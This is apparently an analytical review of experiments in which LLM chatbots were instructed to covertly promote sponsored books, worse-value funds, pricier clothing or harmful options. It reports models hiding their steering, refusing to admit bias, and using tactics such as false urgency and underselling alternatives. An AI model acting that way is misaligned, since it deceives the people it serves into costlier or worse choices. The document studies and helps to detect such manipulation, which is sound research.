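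Participants mostly began to see the advertisements negatively after reaching the survey questions about them. A survey question can thus prompt people to reconsider an experience that hadn't bothered them at the time. This is a problem for any measure of detection taken after the choice. Someone who reports noticing the steering may have been suspicious while shopping, or may have realized it only when she read the question, too late to protect her. Others may have noticed something while shopping and forgotten it by the time of the survey.

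Memory probably wasn't a big problem in the book experiment, because the whole session took about 11 minutes and people could see the books again while marking them. But chatbot users reached the question about bias twelfth, after rating how much they enjoyed the assistant and how relevant its recommendations felt. Someone who has just praised the assistant may not want to call it biased. A participant might also notice a book getting extra praise and take it for enthusiasm rather than bias. And the recommendations were arguably fair, because the five books were the closest matches to the request and only their order and descriptions were biased.

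Researchers could reduce these problems by first asking an open question, such as what people noticed about the recommendations, and only then asking about promotion. They could ask people to rate their suspicion instead of answering yes or no, and then calculate d′ at several thresholds. They could also ask everyone to name the book that the system had favoured most, with a bonus for the right answer. People who had a suspicion but were reluctant to call it bias would then be counted as noticing.

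### Noticing without resisting

Werner and colleagues found a swing of about 36%, and the steering had a clear effect even on people who noticed it. People who hadn't noticed it followed it somewhat more often, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.09).

This does not show how much noticing protects people, because nobody assigned them at random to notice. The assistant is likely to push back harder when a customer says she prefers the other novel. In one published exchange, a user leaned towards *Norwegian Wood*, and the assistant praised it briefly before arguing for *Kafka on the Shore*. People with firm tastes may therefore see more obvious steering and also be harder to sway. If so, those who notice would follow the steering less often even if noticing had no effect.

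The opposite bias is also possible. People who followed the assistant's advice may not want to admit that it influenced them, or may have come to believe that the recommended book was their own preference. They would then say they noticed nothing, which would make the group that reported noticing nothing appear more persuadable than it was.

To find out whether knowing about the steering protects people, researchers have to randomly assign who knows about it. Disclosing the steering to a randomly chosen group does this imperfectly, because people can miss or ignore what they are told.

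### A warning and a label

In the Explicit arm, 222 of 400 participants (55.5%) chose a sponsored book despite the warning and the "Sponsored" labels. This persuasion rate is 5.7 percentage points (pp) lower than in Chat–Persuasion, where the promotion was secret. After correction for ten comparisons, the interval for the difference runs from −15.2 to 3.8 pp.

Salvi and colleagues predicted that disclosure would lower the persuasion rate, but found no statistically significant effect. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the interval includes both a small increase and a reduction of 15 pp, which would cancel more than a third of the chatbot's effect above chance. Even without the correction, the interval runs from −12.6 to 1.1 pp. If the true effect is −5.7 pp, a study would need about 1,200 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly three times as many as this one had.

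The data show that this kind of disclosure leaves most of the effect in place. With a reduction of 15.2 percentage points, 46% of people would still choose a sponsored book, compared with 20% by chance. The disclosure may or may not have a modest benefit.

The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because the Chat–Persuasion arm ran in January and the Explicit arm in February. If the February participants happened to be 4 pp more inclined to follow a chatbot, the true effect of disclosure would be close to −10 pp. Disclosure could also have looked more effective than it was if news about advertising in chatbots had made the February participants warier. The researchers cite a report from early 2026 that ChatGPT was getting advertisements. Running another group without disclosure in February would have removed this doubt.

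"Disclosure" here means the warning, the label and a change to the model's instructions, which no longer required secrecy and told it to mention a book's sponsorship whenever it discussed the book outside the labelled display. Some models presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Others may have promoted the books more readily when they could be open about the sponsorship. GPT-5.2's persuasion rate rose from 47.6% without disclosure, the lowest of the five models, to 60.0% with it. The other four models' rates fell by an average of about 10 percentage points.

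With only about 80 people per model in each arm, this contrast could be due to chance, especially as it stands out only after comparing all five models. But if it is real, the average of −5.7 pp combines the effect of a useful warning for shoppers with that of a stronger sales pitch from one model. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some people only the warning, some only the label and some both, while keeping the book descriptions the same.

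It is also unclear how many people took in the disclosure. Only 39.9% of people in the Explicit arm reported noticing any bias, although the system had told all of them about the promotion. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them with bias in the chatbot's advice. Someone who thinks of bias as hidden could also honestly answer no and score zero, even if she could have identified every sponsored book. The arm's 35.1% accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many people saw the labels. To measure that, the survey would have had to ask which books were sponsored.

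Still, the share of people who reported bias was 17.6 pp higher in the Explicit arm than in Chat–Persuasion. If disclosure worked only by making those extra people aware of the bias, a drop of 5.7 pp in sponsored choices would mean that about a third of them changed their choice. The estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than two thirds. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of adding this disclosure to a shop than about the effect of a shopper understanding that the chatbot is trying to sell her something.

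Even shoppers who understood the label had no strong reason to avoid a sponsored book. Sponsored books were drawn at random, so on average they were as good a match as the others, and a shopper might still like what she had read about one. Disclosure could have a larger effect where people expect the sponsored option to be worse.

The label was also only on the book that the chatbot praised, and nothing warned shoppers that the chatbot was underselling the other four. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to check the descriptions for eleven sales techniques, and counted a technique only if all three found it. In Chat–Persuasion, caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 pp more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 pp more common. These two techniques predicted sponsored choices better than any form of praise did. The pattern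 was almost the same in the Explicit arm, where shoppers saw the label.

This evidence about techniques is only correlational, because the models chose their own techniques and may have adapted them to the customer. But it suggests that a warning might work better if it described what the chatbot was doing. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested private warnings from a second language model during the conversation. In its study of 120 people, the warnings cut successful steering from 65.4% to 30.4%, but also reduced the success of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points.

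### Hiding the sales pitch

In the Subtle arm, where the chatbot tried to avoid suspicion, the persuasion rate was 40.7%, 20.5 pp lower than in Chat–Persuasion (interval −29.9 to −11.1 pp) but still 13.8 pp higher than in Chat–Placement (4.9 to 22.8 pp). These comparisons also span January and February, but a difference between the two groups of participants is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

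In the Subtle arm, bias detection accuracy fell to 9.5%, and the researchers conclude that concealment makes the influence "nearly invisible". The detection rate of 14.6% was not significantly higher than the 10.7% in Chat–Placement. But people in the Subtle arm who reported bias marked the right books much more often, so some of them had noticed the steering.

The models mainly concealed the steering by doing less of it. The gap between unsponsored and sponsored books shrank from 42 to 8 pp for flat descriptions and from 55 to 38 pp for caveats. The models still connected sponsored books with the customer's tastes more often than unsponsored ones, but this gap fell from 65 pp in Chat–Persuasion to 33 pp. Descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer on average, compared with 67 in Chat–Persuasion, although the instructions had asked for similar lengths. A statistical model that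 includes these techniques and several measures of language leaves less than 2 pp of the 20.5 pp gap in persuasion unexplained, but this analysis is also only correlational.

Compared with Chat–Placement, the open pitch raised sponsored choices by 34.4 pp and the subtle pitch by 13.8 pp, or 40% as much. The open pitch raised detection accuracy by 14.3 pp and the subtle pitch by 5.9 pp, or 41% as much. These ratios are uncertain, but they give no sign that the subtle pitch was harder to notice relative to how much it persuaded people. A milder pitch with no instruction to hide anything might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't test one.

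The models' results in the Subtle arm ranged from 28.7% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. None of the differences between models was significant after correction, though they could mean that some models are better than others at persuading people discreetly.

The Explicit and Subtle arms belong to the same study, so comparing them avoids the problem with the dates. The rate of sponsored choices was 14.8 pp higher (5.3 to 24.3 pp) in the Explicit arm, where the chatbot labelled sponsored books and pushed them hard, than in the Subtle arm, where it promoted them gently and concealed the promotion.

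## Did the chatbot lead people to a worse choice?

The sponsored books in the book experiment were, on average, as good a match as the others, so the 61.2% persuasion rate doesn't mean that people ended up with worse books. No general ranking determines which of two decent novels a particular person should read.

Suppose a shopper would value the five books in her row at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 cents. If she can tell from the catalogue text which one she would like most, she picks the 90-cent book. A randomly sponsored book is worth 50 cents to her on average, so following the chatbot costs her an average of 40 cents. If she can't tell the books apart from the catalogue text, her own pick is also worth 50 cents on average, and following the chatbot costs her nothing on average. The persuasion rate could be the same in both cases. The sales rate wouldn't show the loss, because all five values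 are below the dollar on offer. Her confidence and satisfaction can't establish whether she chose worse either, because she never finds out what the other books were like.

Advice can still harm people when tastes differ. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) models a seller who gives personalised advice to customers with different tastes, and shows that under some conditions the seller sometimes recommends purchases that reduce welfare. To detect such harm, an experiment needs either an option that is worse for everyone or a measure of quality or fit that doesn't depend on what people chose.

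Researchers can measure how well a choice suits someone by asking what they want before they get any advice. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, recorded people's preferences before giving them choices with personalised recommendations. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, people chose options with a higher expected value. Asking first matters because advice can change what people want, a concern that Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) raise about algorithmic advice on health insurance in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* If researchers asked only afterwards, someone who had adopted the adviser's preferences would seem to have chosen well.

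### Two funds that track the same index

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice in which one option is worse whatever a person's tastes. In April and May 2026, they asked people on Prolific to choose between two index funds, which are funds that track a stock index. Both tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees.

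Each investor received 100 experimental currency units (ECU) in each of six periods, and 400 ECU were worth £1. She first decided how much to put into the fund every period, from 15 to 100 ECU. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Only then did she see the exact fees and choose a fund:

| Fund | Order commission, from each payment | Management fee, from the final value |
|---|---|---|
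| A | 2 ECU | 9% |
| B | 6 ECU | 3% |

Let *x* be the amount she pays in each period, β the order commission and α the management fee. Let *S* be what six payments of 1 ECU would have grown to by the end if there were no fees. She then receives

(*x* − β) × (1 − α) × *S*.

*S* depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds and drops out of the comparison. Fund A pays more if

(*x* − β_A)(1 − α_A) > (*x* − β_B)(1 − α_B).

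Multiplying this out and solving for *x* gives

*x* < [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B).

With the experiment's fees, the right-hand side is (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 4 / 0.06, or about 66.7. Investors could pay in only whole ECU, so A is better for payments up to 66 ECU and B for payments of 67 or more. With 45 ECU, A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 times *S* and B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 times *S*. With 100 ECU, A gives 89.2 times *S* and B gives 91.2 times *S*.

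The better fund pays more in every possible market, so it is the better choice however much risk an investor likes. Economists say it dominates the other fund. The investor also fixed *x* before getting any advice, so nothing the adviser told her could change which fund was better for her.

It is hard to see which fund is better because each has one lower fee than the other. One shortcut is to add the management fee to the commission as a percentage of the payment. For a payment of 100 ECU, the total is 9% + 2% = 11% for A and 3% + 6% = 9% for B. The fund with the lower total is always better here, but only because the researchers chose fees for which this shortcut works.

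### Promoting the better fund or the worse one

In two of the arms, investors talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which promoted a randomly chosen fund. It was given the fees and the amount the investor was paying in, and was told to steer undecided people subtly and never admit to favouring a fund. When the researchers separately asked the same model to identify the better fund for 1,000 random amounts, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice in the experiment came from the instructions rather than from errors in arithmetic.

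Greubel and colleagues presented the first of these chatbots as neutral, but it promoted a fund just as the second did. They presented the second as a service of the investor's bank, with another participant playing the bank. In two further arms, people gave the advice. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Arm | Investors | When the adviser promoted the worse fund | When the adviser promoted the better fund | Swing |
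|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 300 | 63.7% (no promotion) | 63.7% (no promotion) | None |
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 600 | 34.4% | 87.2% | 53 pp |
| Bank's chatbot | 600 | 35.2% | 90.0% | 55 pp |
| Human lay adviser | 600 | 48.8% | 80.1% | 31 pp |
| Human professional (exploratory) | 200 | 38.4% | 82.2% | 44 pp |

Compared with no advice, the neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 pp when it promoted the better fund (95% interval about 17 to 30 pp) and lowered it by 29.3 pp when it promoted the worse one (22 to 36 pp). More people would have chosen correctly than wrongly without advice, so the chatbot could mislead more people than it could correct. By the economists' persuasion rate, which accounts for this, it corrected at least 65% of those who would have chosen wrongly and misled at least 46% of those who would have chosen correctly.

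About 61% of this chatbot's users chose the better fund, averaged over the cases where it promoted that fund and those where it promoted the worse one. That is close to the 63.7% who chose it without advice. A chatbot can therefore strongly influence choices and do hardly any harm on average if the option it promotes is picked at random, as it also was in the book experiment. Real sellers don't choose at random, and they have a reason to promote the fund with the higher fees.

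The 63.7% is also less impressive than it looks. Without advice, 87.7% of investors who should have chosen B did so, but only 28.1% of those who should have chosen A did, much worse than chance. Most people evidently chose B however much they had invested, perhaps because they looked only at the management fee. When the neutrally presented chatbot promoted A, correct choices fell to 48.4% among investors who should have chosen B and rose to 74.4% among those who should have chosen A. So the chatbot misled many people who would otherwise have chosen correctly, but probably few of them would have known why B was better.

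Choosing the wrong fund cost little. The funds differ by (4 − 0.06*x*) × *S*, ignoring the sign. The index rose by 30% with a probability of 70% and otherwise fell by 10%, so *S* averages about 11.1. The wrong fund costs someone who pays in 15 ECU about 9p on average, and someone who pays in 100 ECU about 6p. Near the threshold, it costs a fraction of a penny. Real investors may check more carefully when they stand to lose thousands, although Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that some buy more expensive funds with essentially the same holdings.

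### A bank with something to gain

The researchers expected people to be warier of the bank's chatbot. They told investors that the person playing the bank would get a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. This made no clear difference. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, 0.8 percentage points more people chose correctly with the bank's version, with an interval from about −7 to 9 points. The paper calls the chatbot's influence "undiminished", but the data are also consistent with a modest protective effect, as are the data on the "Sponsored" label in the book experiment.

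This disclosure was also vaguer than a label. A suspicious investor knew that the bank had an interest, but not which fund served that interest. Even if she guessed correctly, she still had to work out which fund was better for her.

Investors' satisfaction with the advice was a poor guide to its quality. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically significant but small for advice that changed the share of correct choices by 53 percentage points. Human lay advisers averaged 3.55 across both cases, so they scored lower than the chatbot promoting the worse fund, even though it left far fewer people with the right fund.

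### Were human advisers less harmful?

A human adviser is a useful comparison because a chatbot that gives bad advice may still be no worse than the person it replaces. In the lay adviser arm, Greubel and colleagues paired each investor with another participant, who acted as the adviser and chatted with the investor by text. The adviser earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the adviser had to promote, which was far more than the investor could lose.

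The fairest comparison is between the lay advisers and the bank's chatbot, because investors in both arms knew that someone might profit from their choice. The chatbot got 9.9 pp more people than the advisers did to choose the better fund when told to promote it (interval about 4 to 15 pp), and 13.6 pp more to choose the worse fund when told to promote that one (6 to 22 pp).

Lay advisers are a weak benchmark, since many of them would probably have chosen the wrong fund themselves. The researchers added 200 investors advised by people who described themselves on Prolific as financial advisers. These professionals were more persuasive than the lay advisers, especially when promoting the worse fund. They trailed the two chatbot arms combined by 6.4 pp when promoting the better fund and by 3.6 pp when promoting the worse one. Only about 100 of the added investors were steered toward each fund,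 so both gaps could be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot is more dangerous than a professional with the same incentive.

The length of the conversations can't explain the chatbots' lead over people, because investors most often sent a single message whether their adviser was human or not. The lead was also practically unchanged when the researchers accounted for the types of argument that advisers used, even though these differed. Lay human advisers appealed to returns or performance in 47 of their 600 conversations, although both funds followed the same index, while the chatbots did so once in 1,200.

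They then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who had given the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.22 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.73, and adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbots' lead from 12.2 to 2.2 pp. A model may rate text in its own style more highly, but Claude Haiku 4.5, from another company, gave similar results. Even so, this doesn't explain much, because it shows only that advice rated as more persuasive persuaded more people. Knowing whether they were talking to a machine may also have affected investors' choices, and no arm varied the adviser's label while keeping the advice the same.

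The comparisons between arms also assume that the investors in each arm were comparable. Live pairing made it impractical to run all the arms at once, so they ran one after another, and their participants differed somewhat. In the no-advice arm, 37% of investors came from Europe, compared with 54% in the lay adviser arm. Adjusting for such differences hardly changes the results. The swings don't depend on this adjustment, because a random draw within each arm decided which fund the adviser promoted.

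*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used another independent standard, the accuracy of stock price forecasts. Participants could buy advice from an algorithm, financial experts or their peers before making their own forecasts. They were willing to pay the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was no more accurate than the alternatives. People can therefore be worse off even with honest advice if they pay more for it than it is worth.

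### Spending more on clothes

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that came closer to ordinary shopping. In it, 265 people each had €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon, and they kept whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

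People in the chatbot arms spent more than those using search, and the customised chatbot raised spending by more than a euro on average. Zac and Gal measured quality by the products' Amazon user ratings and found no meaningful differences between the arms. They conclude that conversational AI "raised prices without improving value".

The extra spending is a real cost, much larger than the pennies at stake in the fund experiment. It is less certain that people got nothing for it. One extra euro wouldn't normally buy a much better T-shirt, and if the arms were equal in size, each had only about 66 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in quality.

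Customers may also judge a product relative to its price. A thin €6 T-shirt can earn the same four and a half stars as a sturdier €12 one, because buyers expected less of it. Some ratings are also fake. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, finds that they lead people to make worse purchases. If sellers of cheap clothes buy more fake reviews than established brands do, the brands' clothes would be better than cheap ones with the same rating.

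Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to brands. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots more often recommended well-known brands. Some shoppers would gladly pay a euro more for a familiar brand. The ratings don't show whether the people in the experiment were among them, so the experiment is evidence that they paid more for products with similar ratings, but not that they made a mistake.

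People who used the chatbots reported less trust and found the task harder than people who used ordinary search, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they spent more. In the book experiment, by contrast, participants preferred the chatbot.

### Options that the researchers ranked

Another solution is to write the options so that one is clearly best. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary situations each. About half made decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

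Every situation had four options, shown in random order. For purchases, the best option met the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. Another had the marks of an online scam, another was over budget with unnecessary features, and the last looked cheap but required a subscription that eventually pushed the total over budget. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

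A neutral chatbot tried to help, a manipulative one had instructions to push one harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as creating false urgency. For purchases, harmful shifts occurred in 28.3% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the third. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two.) For emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates.

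A "harmful shift" includes switching from one harmful option to another, so these percentages don't show how many people gave up the best option. The share who ended up with the best option is easier to interpret. For purchases, that share, which combines people who switched to the best option and people who stayed with it, was 48% with the neutral chatbot, 15% with the manipulative one and 16% with the one that used tactics. The gap of more than 30 percentage points is similar in size to the effect of promoting the worse fund, although the two effects come from comparisons with different conditions.

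Each participant gave three answers, but the main tests treat these as if they came from different people, which exaggerates the precision of the results. Even if each participant were counted only once, the neutral and manipulative chatbots would still differ in harmful shifts for purchases by about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The ranking is open to more doubt. More than half of the purchase choices were still harmful after a conversation with the neutral chatbot. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, but others may have disagreed with the researchers about which choice was better. The budget was imaginary, so exceeding it cost them nothing, and some might have preferred the tracker with more features. For the emotional problems, the researchers ranked taking active steps above venting because psychological studies associate it with better mental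 health, but what is better on average may not be best for everyone. The fund experiment avoids this problem, because nobody benefits from paying more for the same index.

Most people again found the harmful advice helpful. For purchases, 87% found the manipulative chatbot helpful, compared with 79% for the version that used tactics and 98% for the neutral one.

### What a clear ranking costs

Dominated choices occur in real markets, mostly where sellers offer the same thing at different prices. Finance has many examples. Greubel and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has stated that recommending a costlier product is not in a retail customer's best interest if everything else is equal, and they propose that firms check chatbots' recommendations for dominated products. Such a check would work for two funds with the same holdings, but not for most novels, shirts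 or restaurants.

The requirement also affects what an experiment can measure. If the worse option is obvious, hardly anyone will choose it without a strong push. Greubel and colleagues made the comparison difficult so that advice would be useful, and their investors may have followed the chatbot because they didn't know the answer. Someone choosing a thriller isn't looking for a correct answer, and may be easier or harder to steer. We therefore can't use the 29.3 pp figure to estimate the harm done in the bookshop.

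Researchers could keep a shopping experiment realistic and still rank the options clearly by offering identical products from different sellers. If a chatbot persuaded people to pay €14 for a T-shirt sold elsewhere for €11 with the same delivery and returns, the extra €3 would get them nothing. This method would detect overcharging but not a poor match between the product and the buyer.

To measure whether the chatbot in the book experiment led people to books that suited them less well, researchers could ask people before shopping how much they would pay for each of a few dozen books, with a real chance of having to buy at that price. The chatbot would then recommend books from the same list. For each person, researchers would calculate the gap between the highest price she gave any book in the row and the price she gave the one she chose. The harm would be how much larger this gap was than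 for people using a neutral chatbot. But pricing the books first would make people think harder about what they wanted, which could make them harder to persuade than ordinary shoppers. The prices would also reflect only how much people expected to enjoy the books. Asking again after they had read the books would be better, if enough people read them.

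## What could distort the results?

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start. Participants may still guess the purpose of the study, quit halfway or let a program answer for them, and the language model may not follow its instructions. Any of these could shift the persuasion rate, the sales rate or the detection score in the book experiment.

### Guessing what the researchers want

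People who guess that a study is about persuasion may choose the promoted book to be helpful, or avoid it to show that they can't be fooled. The purpose is much easier to guess in Chat–Persuasion, where the chatbot enthusiastically praises one book in every row, than in Search–Placement, where every book has a neutral description. A demand effect could therefore raise or lower the persuasion rate in Chat–Persuasion alone, and comparing it with the other arms would not separate this from the effect of the sales talk.

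The detection rate is more easily distorted, because asking participants whether they noticed bias suggests that there was some, and they lose nothing by saying yes. The sales rate is probably the least distorted of the three, at least before the debriefing, since participants can't easily tell which answer the researchers hope for.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes a way to bound the size of a demand effect by provoking one on purpose. Researchers tell some participants that they expect people to do more of something than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. If the hidden demand effect is weaker than the effect of these hints, people's natural behaviour lies between the two results.

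Applied to the bookshop, let *L* and *H* be the shares who choose a sponsored book after the "less" hint and the "more" hint, and let *a* be the share who would choose one if nobody wanted to please the researchers. Then *L* ≤ *a* ≤ *H* in each arm. For a treatment arm T and a comparator C, the true effect lies within these limits:

*LT* − *HC* ≤ *aT* − *aC* ≤ *HT* − *LC*.

In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues tried this on eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money or making risky choices. The limits were 0.13 standard deviations apart on average. A stronger hint ("You will do us a favor if you…") widened the gap to 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

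The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 49 pp in Chat–Persuasion and 44 pp in Chat–Placement. If the bookshop resembles the average task and the limits lie evenly around each measured share, the effect of the instruction to persuade would be between about 28 and 40 pp with the weak hints, rather than exactly 34.4. With the strong hints, it would be between about 6.5 and 62 pp, before allowing for chance. Hints could explain away most of the result only if participants felt something like a direct request for a favour, and if it pushed them in opposite directions in the two arms.

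Salvi and colleagues did not run such a test, but it would be easy to add. As the hint, researchers could tell participants that they expect people to pick the book the assistant recommends most warmly, which would reveal nothing about sponsorship. The method assumes that participants mostly do what the researchers want. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this in their tasks, but participants seem more likely to defy researchers in a study about manipulation.

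Other researchers have also found it hard to produce demand effects online. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis, which didn't change the treatment effects. Paying people to behave as the researchers expected sometimes changed them, but not on average. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested 2,254 people on Prolific. Learning the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers expected, but there was no sign that it changed what they did.

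In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imitated a dishonest researcher by pushing participants in opposite directions in the two conditions of a comparison. Even this didn't eliminate or reverse any of the effects they tested, in the laboratory or online.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combines 252 results from 52 studies, explicit cues about the hypothesis shifted participants' answers towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied widely. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

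The effects may also be weak because participants hardly read what is on the screen and so don't act on the hypothesis, a possibility raised in *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog. People who skim would also miss some of a chatbot's sales talk, so inattention would make the measured persuasion rate too low. The attention checks and the prospect of a real book help reduce this problem.

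### Who takes part and who stays

Everyone in the book experiment had told Prolific that they were willing to join studies involving deception. Such people may be more watchful than ordinary shoppers, which would raise detection and lower persuasion, or more easy-going, which would lower detection and raise persuasion. The filter affects every arm, so it distorts the levels within each arm more than the differences between arms. Since the Explicit arm involved no deception, researchers could run it with and without the filter to see whether the results change.

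The screening for eBook readers also took place before participants were assigned to arms. It removed about 65% of respondents, close to the 70% of US adults who reported not reading eBooks in a 2021 Pew survey that Salvi and colleagues cite. This suggests that few people lied about their reading habits to qualify. Regular readers may recognise more of the titles and rely less on the chatbot's descriptions. If so, the persuasion rate would be higher among other people.

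Dropout after assignment is a greater threat to the results than dropout before it, because the assigned condition can cause people to leave. A chatbot takes time to answer and sometimes fails, and an annoying one may drive away the people who would have resisted it. The remaining participants are then easier to persuade and perhaps less likely to notice bias.

The paper doesn't report how many people quit each arm. The researchers replaced people they had excluded, so the almost equal sizes of the final groups don't show that dropout was similar across arms. The 3,726 people screened out and the 2,012 in the final sample add up to 5,738, and 3,726 is 64.9% of that, which matches the published figure of about 65%. Either very few people passed the screening and then quit or failed a later check, or the published percentage leaves them out.

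Dropouts can't plausibly explain the main result. Suppose, as a worst case, that everyone who quit Chat–Persuasion would have chosen an unsponsored book. If 10% of those who started had quit, counting them would lower the persuasion rate from 61.2% to 55.1% (0.9 × 61.2). To lower it to the 26.8% of Chat–Placement, 56% would have had to quit.

Dropouts could distort the measured effect of the "Sponsored" label. If 10% of the Explicit arm left because of the warning, and all of them would have refused the sponsored books, the arm's persuasion rate would be 50.0% instead of 55.5%. Disclosure would then lower the persuasion rate by about 11 percentage points, roughly twice the published estimate.

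Researchers can guard against distortion from dropouts by reporting how many people start and finish in each arm, and whether those who quit differ from the rest. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people assigned to a human were less likely to be matched with a partner, because a canvasser had to be available. The researchers report that neither the missed matches nor the longer wait for a human altered the AI's advantage.

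### Participants who let an AI answer

Salvi and colleagues told participants that they would be excluded for using AI tools, but the paper doesn't describe any way of detecting those who used them anyway. A participant might paste the five book descriptions into her own chatbot and ask which is best, which would add a second adviser to the experiment. Or a program that controls a web browser might do the whole study for her.

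Suppose programs that complete surveys automatically made up 10% of the participants in Chat–Persuasion. If they clicked on books at random, the persuasion rate among the real people would be (61.2 − 0.1 × 20) / 0.9 = 65.8%. If they always took the sponsored book, it would be (61.2 − 10) / 0.9 = 56.9%. The measured sales rate would probably be too low, because people who automate paid surveys want money and would have their programs take the dollar. If all the programs took it, the sales rate among real people would be 41.8% instead of 37.6%. The detection score could be too high, since a program can easily compare five descriptions, while bored people may not.

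In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced that share but did not necessarily improve the data. Nobody in their sample used a browser agent. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) supports the claim in its title and also finds that researchers routinely approve these submissions.

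These surveys probably overstate the risk for a shopping task, where people mostly click and write little, but the risk is growing. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that checks designed to catch inattentive people may no longer separate people from machines. The book experiment uses such checks, and a current language model can read a long paragraph to the end and recognise that crossing the Atlantic on a tablet is impossible.

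Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, find that simple AI use is easy to spot, but existing detectors do little better than chance against agents that play a complete invented persona. These agents still leave traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these traces improves detection.

Other checks still work well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including instructions aimed at AI. The book experiment took place in January and February 2026 on one of the platforms with fewer bots, so they probably didn't affect the results much. Anyone repeating it now would need these extra checks.

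### The model is part of the treatment

The treatment in Chat–Persuasion is the text that five commercial models wrote in response to a page of instructions. Companies update and withdraw models, so repeating the experiment under the same product name may test a different model. Conversations also differ even between two people with the same request, so other researchers can repeat the procedure but not the exact words.

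To make that possible, researchers need to record the exact version of the model, the dates, the full instructions and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the wording varies at random. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, for example, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report using GPT-4o in March 2025 with a temperature of 0.1. A shopping experiment should also save every conversation, the search results behind it, and any errors or delays. Salvi and colleagues publish their models, dates and complete instructions, and promise to release the data and code when the paper is published.

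A model may also refuse its instructions or follow them only partly. A low persuasion rate could then mean either that people resisted or that the model made little attempt to persuade them. Researchers can tell which by checking what the model wrote. In Chat–Persuasion, superlatives and emotional praise were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, so the models were clearly attempting to persuade.

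Checking that a model can persuade people matters most when its measured effect is small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports modest effects from an assistant that covertly argued about a universal basic income, so the researchers tested separately whether their models could persuade people on that subject. They randomly assigned people to DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. Both models were persuasive, and DeepSeek raised support for the assigned position by 0.56 standard deviations relative to a placebo. The small effect therefore isn't explained by models that were unable to persuade.

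In the book experiment, the prompts for Chat–Persuasion and Chat–Persuasion Subtle told the models that users had consented to being deceived. Developers train models to avoid deceiving people, so this statement may have made the models more likely to comply and raised the persuasion rate. The statement was true in the experiment; a real shop could also include it, but would be lying. The prompt also told the models that they were part of an experiment.

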